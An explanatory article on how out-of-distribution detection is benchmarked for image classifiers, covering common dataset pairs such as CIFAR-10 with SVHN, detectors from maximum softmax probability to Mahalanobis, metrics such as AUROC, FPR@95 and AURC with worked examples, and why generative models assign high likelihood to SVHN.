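# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in image classification: conventional test sets, near-OoD samples and shifted samples

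## What does an out-of-distribution benchmark consist of?

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection means detecting that a picture belongs to none of those classes, so that the system around the classifier can discard the answer, ask a person or switch to a safer method. Benchmarks for this task mix images from the training distribution with images from outside it and measure how well a detector tells them apart.

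A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), can only assign an image to one of those classes. If it is given a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs, it picks the class with the largest of its ten outputs and labels the digit as, for example, a frog or a ship. Its confidence in that label can also be high. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a confidence of 0.99 for one such house number, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

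### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the training images. An OoD image comes from a different distribution, and in most benchmarks it shows no object of any training class.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put this in terms of two distributions. Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of images and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability of each label $y$ given an image $x$. Ordinary testing assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, $p_{train}(x) = p_{test}(x)$. With OoD images that assumption fails: $p_{train}(x) \neq p_{ood}(x)$. Two cases follow:

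- If $p_{train}(y \mid x) = p_{ood}(y \mid x)$, the images look different but the old labels still apply. A blurred photograph of a truck still shows a truck.
- If $p_{train}(y \mid x) \neq p_{ood}(y \mid x)$, the images show categories that were absent from training. The house number belongs here.

The notation is looser than it looks. An inequality between two distributions does not settle whether one particular image is OoD, since the distributions may overlap. And a probability over ten CIFAR-10 labels has no correct value for a house number, so the second case only makes sense with a wider set of labels in mind. In practice most benchmark builders go by the class list: either the picture shows something on it or it doesn't. (Visual resemblance to the training images is a further question, and the terms "near", "far" and "shifted" deal with it.)

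Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field with almost the same task, which is to classify images of known classes and reject the rest. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fit both into one framework, together with anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), puts the two in the same category because both involve several ID classes and require the system to keep classifying ID images correctly. They differ mostly in how their tests are conventionally built. Open-set benchmarks usually divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown ones, while OoD benchmarks usually add a second dataset. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, did both. They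 trained one classifier only on the dogs in ImageNet and tested it on the other ImageNet classes, and trained another on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found a strong correlation between the results, so the distinction between the two fields' tests may matter less than their different names suggest.

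### Why every benchmark uses a proxy

Anything outside the training distribution counts as OoD, so the set of possible OoD inputs is infinite, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it includes house numbers, chest X-rays, screenshots, camels and random noise. No test set covers all of these, and nobody can draw a fair random sample from them, because "everything else" is not a distribution with known proportions of each kind of input.

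Each benchmark uses an available collection of images as a proxy for unknown inputs. The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces this practice, and the term "out-of-distribution detection", to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel repurposed public datasets instead, which made evaluation easy to run and repeat.

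Every result depends on the dataset chosen as the proxy. A high score with SVHN is evidence that a detector can flag images of house numbers, but it may not flag camels as well. Much of the later argument over benchmarks is about how far such results extend to other kinds of images.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark result depends on a trained classifier, an ID test set, an OoD test set, a detector and a metric. The detector is a rule that scores each image, with a higher score meaning the image is more likely to be ID, and rejects images that score below a threshold. The metric summarizes the scores from both test sets as a single number.

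One of the original experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel has all five. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The ID test set was the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images held back from training, and the OoD test set came from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The detector used the classifier's highest class probability as its score. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OoD image. The detector achieved 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

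Changing one part of a benchmark can change a detector's score. With the same classifier, trained on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), one detector scored 99% when the OoD images were uniform random noise and 85% when they were letters in various typefaces. A detector's score is therefore incomplete without a description of the OoD images used.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only ID images, at a level that accepts a high fraction of them, customarily 95%. This matches real use, where nobody knows in advance which OoD images will turn up. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) complain that the other settings of most earlier methods had been tuned on a type of anomaly that also appeared in the test, which makes the test too easy.

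A handful of datasets supply most of the images in the older benchmarks:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
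| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants, people, objects and scenes, colour | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers, colour | 10 | 32 × 32 | 73,257 / 26,032 |
| ImageNet-1k | Animals, plants and objects, colour photographs | 1,000 | Varies; often resized to 224 × 224 | About 1.28 million / 50,000 (validation) |

The conventional pairs are MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN or CIFAR-100. The images in each pair are the same size, so one network can process both datasets without resizing, which probably helped make the pairs popular. In larger tests, the in-distribution set is nearly always the ImageNet-1k validation set, which *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes as the reference for the most popular large-scale benchmarks.

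### Types of classifier

Most of the detectors below can be used with any of three kinds of network. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, slides small learned filters across the image and combines the local patterns they detect into larger ones. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and computes a representation of each patch that can include information from all the others. A vision-language model, such as CLIP, is trained on images paired with text and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.

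That last procedure has a simple formula. Let $h(x)$ be the model's vector for the image and $t_c$ its vector for the name of class $c$, both scaled to length 1. Then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x)^\top t_c / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(h(x)^\top t_j / \tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments of Rozumnyi and colleagues. The tester simply writes down the class list. "In-distribution" then comes to mean "on the list", whatever pictures the training data contained.

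### Detectors that use the classifier's output

For all the scores below, a higher value means the input is more likely to be ID, though some papers use the opposite sign. All but the last are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

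$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p(y = k \mid x)$. It is based on the idea that a classifier tends to be less confident about unfamiliar images.

Softmax entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread across all the classes: $H(x) = -\sum_k p(y = k \mid x) \log p(y = k \mid x)$. A wide spread suggests an unfamiliar image, so the score is $-H(x)$.

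Suppose a classifier with the three classes cat, dog and truck gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The MSP is 0.665. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is

$$-(0.665 \log 0.665 + 0.245 \log 0.245 + 0.090 \log 0.090) \approx 0.83.$$

For three classes, the entropy $H(x)$ ranges from 0, at complete certainty, to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, when each class has probability one third. This output is fairly unsure by either measure. The two measures usually agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which equals $\log K - H(x)$, and found that its results correlated highly with those of the MSP.

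Neither score is a literal measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%. But detection only requires the scores to be ordered correctly, and real digits mostly scored higher than the noise, so the AUROC was still 90%.

Adding 10 to each logit in the example gives 12, 11 and 10, but the probabilities, the MSP and the entropy stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. If ID images tend to produce larger logits than OoD images, this loses useful information. Two popular scores keep the overall level.

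MaxLogit is the largest logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them alike. If two breeds of dog tie at a logit of 12 and everything else is far below, the MSP falls to 0.5 and the image looks out-of-distribution, although it is plainly a dog, while MaxLogit stays at 12. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has few and distinct classes, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, as the ID data, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

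But eight of the ten points in that second figure come from two of the five OoD sets, one of computer-generated blobs and the other of textures. On the set most like the training data, photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the gain was three points, from 61% to 64%.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues combines the logits of all the classes. The energy is $E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}$, where $T$ is a constant that is usually 1, and the score is $-E(x)$. With $T = 1$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of $\log 11.11 \approx 2.41$, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give 12.41. The score then lies between MaxLogit and MaxLogit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and the two scores differ much only when several classes have logits close to the largest.

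Liu and colleagues also show how energy relates to the MSP. With $T = 1$,

$$\log \max_k p(y = k \mid x) = \max_k f_k(x) - (-E(x)).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. This is what happened to the house number at the start. Its confidence was 0.99 against 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 photograph, but its energy score was 7.11 against 11.19. (By the same equation the largest logits must have been about 7.10 and 11.19, so MaxLogit would have separated this pair just as well.)

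A single pair of images overstates the advantage of energy over the MSP. Liu and colleagues found that, at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, energy wrongly accepted 35.59% of the house numbers in the whole SVHN test set, compared with 48.49% for the MSP. By AUROC, however, energy was slightly worse, at 90.96% against 91.89%.

Keeping the level of the logits also has a drawback, because some classes get systematically larger logits than others even when the evidence for the image is no stronger. *TriScore* (2026) describes this problem and proposes subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

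### Detectors that use features or several networks

Just before the logits, a network represents the image as a long list of numbers, its features, which we can write as a vector $\phi(x)$. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, asks how far this vector lies from the nearest class. From the training images one computes the average feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how features vary around those averages. The score is

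$$-\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training images hardly vary.

Lee and colleagues used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. They rejected 32.47% of house numbers using the MSP and 54.51% using the formula above. Adding features from earlier layers and a small calculated change to each input image raised this to 96.42%. Liu and colleagues, who used a WideResNet, let through 48.49% of house numbers with the MSP, which means they rejected 51.51%. That is 19 percentage points more than Lee and colleagues rejected with the same detector and the same two datasets, so a comparison of detectors across papers can easily reflect differences between classifiers.

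The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this, because a model with such clouds yields class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked several modern networks and found that their features often weren't Gaussian. The length of the feature vector varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, and images with short vectors got high scores whether they were ID or not. A plain black image, which activates little in the network, could be mistaken for ID.

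Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing each feature vector by its length, $\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x) / \lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2$, which keeps only its direction, and then applying the same formula. It also computes the class averages and the covariance from the scaled vectors. Averaged over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OoD sets, the share of OoD images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three of the classifiers did not benefit, including two whose training recipe already produced well-behaved feature lengths.

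Feature length, which misleads the Mahalanobis detector, seems to help some other detectors. Wang and colleagues found that scores sensitive to it consistently did well on large-scale tests.

Deep ensembles, from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, change the classifier itself. One trains $M$ networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point and with the images in a different order, and averages their probabilities:

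$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of network $m$. The entropy of this average then serves as the measure of uncertainty. The networks learn to agree on images like those in training, and nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If one network gives a house number a 0.98 probability of being a cat and another a 0.98 probability of being a truck, each is nearly certain, yet in the average no class exceeds 0.5.

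The recommended ensemble has five networks, so it takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and it is not post-hoc in the sense that the other detectors are. It also fails when the networks make the same mistake. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on MNIST digits and tested it on letters, the networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

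## How is a detector's performance measured?

In a small test, five ID images might score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.60, and five OoD images 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The common metrics give quite different values for these ten scores.

### AUROC and FPR@95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image outscores a random OoD one. With five ID and five OoD images, we can find it by counting the 25 pairs of one ID and one OoD image. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 each outscore all five OoD images, those at 0.93 and 0.88 each outscore four, and the one at 0.60 outscores three. The ID image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%.

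The ROC curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OoD images accepted as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is also 0.84. AUROC therefore covers every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use because they reject half of the ID images.

FPR@95 is measured at a single threshold, the highest one that accepts at least 95% of ID images. With five ID images, that means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OoD images (0.95 and 0.70) also score above it, so the FPR@95 is 40%. Because the two metrics measure different things, they can rank detectors differently, as they did for energy and the MSP on SVHN.

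The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is treated as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as positive, and so does this definition of FPR@95. Other papers treat OoD as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OoD at the threshold that catches 95% of OoD images. In the small test, catching all five OoD images means flagging every image that scores 0.95 or lower. That includes three of the five ID images, so the same scores now give an FPR@95 of 60%.

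Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out this mismatch and found that some papers don't state their choice at all. Recent papers still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, reports the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OoD. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

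### AUPR and the mix of images

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. When OoD is the positive class (AUPR-Out), precision is the share of flagged images that are OoD, and recall is the share of OoD images that are flagged. In the small test, starting from the lowest score, the first three images flagged are all OoD, so precision is 1 each time. The fourth OoD image is the fifth image flagged, which gives a precision of 4/5, and the last is the eighth, which gives 5/8. The average of these five values is the AUPR-Out, 88.5%. When ID is the positive class (AUPR-In), the same calculation starting from the highest score gives 85.3%.

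Now suppose the same detector is tested on ten copies of each ID image and the same five OoD images. The AUROC stays at 84%, since the detector orders 210 of 250 pairs correctly. But the fourth OoD image is now the 14th image flagged and the fifth is the 35th, so AUPR-Out falls to 68.6%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two metrics in a form that shows why. Let $t$ be the score of a random OoD image, used as the threshold. Let $q(t)$ be the share of ID images flagged at that threshold, $r(t)$ the share of all images flagged, and $\pi$ the proportion of ID images in the test. Then

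$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[q(t)], \qquad \text{AUPR-Out} = 1 - \pi\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{q(t)}{r(t)}\right].$$

The first formula does not depend on the mix because it contains only a rate within the ID images. In the second, both $\pi$ and $r(t)$ depend on the mix.

In most OoD benchmarks, the proportion of OoD images is whatever the dataset sizes happen to make it. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and SVHN has 26,032, so a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR-Out of about 72% on that pair, compared with 50% when CIFAR-100 supplies the OoD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore printed the random detector's result next to every AUPR. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, the MSP had an AUPR-In of 89% and an AUPR-Out of 97%, but these scores can't be compared directly because guessing gives 33% and 67%, respectively.

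They reported AUPR because they considered AUROC less suitable when one class is much rarer than the other. *What Information Matters?* also warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OoD samples are rare. McDermott and colleagues dispute the general claim that AUPR is the better metric for imbalanced data. Their review of over 1.5 million papers found that authors often make this claim without a citation or cite papers that don't argue for it.

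They argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPR-Out depends on which mistakes matter. Correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring images in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPR-Out most when the pair is among the most suspicious images. AUPR-Out therefore suits an operator who can check only a few alarms, but not one whose main worry is the OoD image that looks almost normal. They see no reason to value one correction over another when comparing detectors with no particular use in mind, which favours AUROC.

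### How many alarms are right?

None of this removes the problem of rarity for someone who has to use the detector. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OoD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 17%. (That is about the best that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with their most accurate supervised classifier on NINCO, a set of photographs of unfamiliar objects.)

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
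|---|---|---|---|
| OoD images | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 578 images flagged, 83 are OoD, or about 14%. If half the images were OoD, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 4,150 OoD images and 250 ID images, so 94% of the flagged images would be OoD.

A lower FPR@95 would hardly help here. With an FPR@95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 OoD images but still flag 495 ID images, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. These false alarms occur because the threshold rejects 5% of a very large number of ID images. Reducing them requires a threshold that accepts more than 95% of ID images, and FPR@95 doesn't measure how many OoD images the detector would miss at that threshold.

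### Sampling error

FPR@95 is a proportion, so the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion applies. If $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of OoD images,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bound holds because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. For a test set of 655 OoD images, the size of the one Rozumnyi and colleagues assembled, the bound is 1.95 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either side of the measured value. A gap of 15 points between two test sets of that size is therefore too large to be explained by sampling noise, but a gap of two points could be due to noise alone. For the five OoD images in the small test, the estimated standard error is 22 points.

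Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger test sets they compared. The standard deviation of the results was between 1.39 and 1.80 points.

The formula assumes that the threshold is fixed and that the images are drawn independently from a single source. It doesn't account for variation from retraining the classifier or from choosing a different source.

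### Calibration error

Some benchmarks also ask whether the classifier's confidence is accurate as a probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it, one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|.$$

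Suppose all predictions fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 90%, and 60% of them are correct. The ECE is 30 points. If only half the predictions were in that bin and the other half were perfectly calibrated, it would be 15. (*Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error", since the value always comes from a finite sample.)

Accuracy can be calculated only when each image has a correct label. Mukhoti and colleagues define shifted samples as semantically similar to the training data, so these images have correct labels. For example, a blurred truck should still be classified as a truck. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses such labels to compare the accuracy and calibration of many methods under dataset shift.

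An image of a house number has no correct label among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Counting every answer as wrong makes accuracy zero in every bin, so the ECE is just the average confidence.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be a poor detector. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 60% has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 50%.

### Criticism of threshold-free metrics

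Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the usual metrics do not show how hard it may be to choose a threshold. AUROC, for example, depends only on the order of the scores. It is 100% if every ID image scores 0.99 and every OoD image 0.01, and also if they score 0.51 and 0.49. In the second case, however, a small error in the threshold would make the detector give every image the same label.

Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). With all scores between 0 and 1, one plots the share of ID images rejected and the share of OoD images accepted against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. The first area equals one minus the mean ID score, and the second equals the mean OoD score. A perfect detector has an AUTC of 0, and an uninformative one has an AUTC of 0.5. In the small test, the means are 0.874 and 0.58, so the AUTC is (0.126 + 0.58)/2 = 0.353.

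This makes the metric easy to compute but also shows its main weakness, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The metric changes when the scores are rescaled. Squaring all ten scores lowers the AUTC to 0.302, which looks like an improvement, but the detector can still make exactly the same decisions as before. Logits and energies have no natural range from 0 to 1, so comparing them by AUTC requires choosing a rescaling, and the result depends on that choice. AUROC avoids this problem, which matters a good deal when the scores are as different as an MSP and a Mahalanobis distance.

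A second complaint, which seems stronger, is that benchmarks often use a separate threshold for each OoD set, whereas a deployed system has one threshold for everything. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, one of them ODIN, which computes the MSP after rescaling the logits and slightly altering each input. With a threshold chosen for SVHN, ODIN wrongly rejected 18.51% of CIFAR-10 images and wrongly accepted the same share of SVHN's house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 50.92% of SVHN images. At a threshold chosen using CIFAR-100, it accepted 17.00% of SVHN images but rejected 19.56% of CIFAR-10 images.

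One recommendation is to set a single threshold from the ID data, or from a separate OoD set kept out of the final test. FPR@95 already sets its threshold from the ID data when ID is the positive class. When OoD is the positive class, it is open to the criticism that the threshold changes with each OoD set. Both versions still rely on the choice of 95%, which *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls arbitrary.

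The argument for threshold-free metrics is that the developer of a detector usually doesn't know where others will use it or how serious its mistakes will be there. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that methods should be benchmarked with a metric that covers all thresholds, and that results at a single threshold should be used to evaluate a particular application. For choosing a detector for an application, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, recommends going by whichever of ranking, false alarms or speed matters most, and not by AUROC alone.

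### Should one score cover all of a classifier's failures?

If a classifier trained on cats and dogs labels a cat as a dog, the image is still ID, so an OoD benchmark counts accepting it as correct. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that this contradicts the purpose most papers give for detectors, to catch a classifier's wrong answers. They propose labelling each image by whether the classifier fails on it, whatever the cause, and testing detectors on ordinary errors, shifted samples and new classes.

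Their metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one accepts images in order of score and records, at each step, the share of accepted images on which the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier labels all five ID images in the small test correctly. After three images the risk is 1/3, because the OoD image at 0.95 counts as an error, and after all ten it is 1/2. The average over the ten steps is 0.27, and lower is better. A more accurate classifier also improves the AURC. This is deliberate, because some detectors alter the classifier, and a change that added easily detected errors would otherwise look like progress.

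By this measure, none of the published methods tested beat softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the MSP did better than the Mahalanobis detector on images from subclasses held out of training, with an AURC of 0.070 compared with 0.158. The Mahalanobis detector did better when the test added new classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet photographs, with 0.222 compared with 0.255. Methods from OoD detection did best on new classes far from the training data and lost most of that advantage elsewhere.

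Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding often hurts the softmax baseline. In 32-bit arithmetic, many probabilities close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1, so those images get the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was 85.85% with 32-bit numbers and 94.90% with 64-bit numbers.

AURC has also been criticized, including by some of the same researchers. Traub and colleagues show that it gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. The OoD image at 0.95 counts as 1/3 of the accepted images at the third step, 1/4 at the fourth, and so on. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides by all the images in the test, so the same mistake counts as 1/10 at every step. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) rank detectors by both measures in *A Systematic Analysis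 of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

Still, one reason to keep the ordinary ID and OoD labels is that they don't depend on the classifier, so every system faces the same test. Jaeger and colleagues accept these labels for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier whose errors can be counted. When they test on new classes, they remove misclassified ID images so that these don't affect the result.

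AURC also reintroduces the dependence on the ratio of ID to OoD images. With a perfect classifier and a perfect detector, it is about 0.15 for equal numbers of ID and OoD images, but 0.37 for the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, because SVHN adds more images that the classifier can't get right.

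## Why are pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN too easy?

The conventional pairs probably became standard more because they were convenient than because they were realistic. The datasets were public and small, and once a few papers had reported results on them, later papers needed the same pairs to compare results. *OODformer* (2021), which detects OoD images with a vision transformer, is typical. It uses CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID data and, following an earlier paper, tests on SVHN and on shrunken copies of ImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scene photographs). Mukhoti and colleagues call the choice of pairs "relatively arbitrary" and see no guarantee that results on them carry over to the real world.

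### A pair that defeated generative models

CIFAR-10 and SVHN looked like a hard pair for a while because of a kind of detector that uses a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the density $p(x)$ of the training images without labels, and the obvious rule is to reject any image with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a type of network that can calculate the density exactly. Trained on CIFAR-10, it gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model would need for each colour value, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the difference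 is about 3,300 bits per image.

The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so a few odd images didn't cause the effect. Two other families of generative model showed it too, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to Fashion-MNIST images. But a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

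Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of the two datasets have roughly the same mean, but those of SVHN vary less. For a simplified Glow, a second-order approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

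Here 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much larger the variance of CIFAR-10 is than that of SVHN in the three colour channels. The $\alpha$ terms depend only on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian on which the model is built. Every term is a square times a positive number, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN for any weights, except in degenerate cases where the difference is zero. It also predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood, which their experiments confirmed.

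An input can have a high likelihood and still be unlike the training data. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away, so a point at the centre is very untypical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes testing whether the likelihood of the inputs is typical of the training data, so that a likelihood can be suspiciously high as well as low.

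Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offered another explanation, that simple images get high likelihoods. As a measure of complexity they used the size of the image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.9 or stronger across a dozen datasets. They also took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and saw the likelihood rise at each step. (Averaging also shrinks the variance of the pixels, so this experiment can't separate their explanation from the one based on variance.)

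Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size from the model's own bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and a higher $S$ meaning more likely OoD. An image that a general-purpose compressor handles much better than the model does is probably not the kind of image on which the model was trained. With Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 8.3% for the plain likelihood to 95.0%. Against CIFAR-100 it rose only from 58.2% to 73.6%, and even that flatters the method a little. The ID scores came from CIFAR-10's training images, and by the same measure CIFAR-10's own test images reached 61.8%, where 50% would be correct.

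Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that input complexity strongly affects their likelihoods and proposes a corrected likelihood ratio.

Meanwhile, detectors built on classifiers did well on the same pair. Serrà and colleagues list an AUROC of 99.1% for the Mahalanobis detector, which was published a year before their paper. The difficulty of a pair therefore depends on the detector as well as the images.

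### How high the scores are

Mukhoti and colleagues trained six convolutional networks and fine-tuned four vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and used softmax entropy as the detector. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC in each group.

| ID data | OoD data | Six convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.70–93.12% | 99.65–99.78% |
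| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.37–88.60% | 98.10–98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 76.33–84.52% | 92.98–95.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.02–81.24% | 91.97–94.62% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the four transformers have almost no room left to improve. On SVHN, the best and worst of them differ by only 0.13 points. Even LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, reaches 98.87% on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST.

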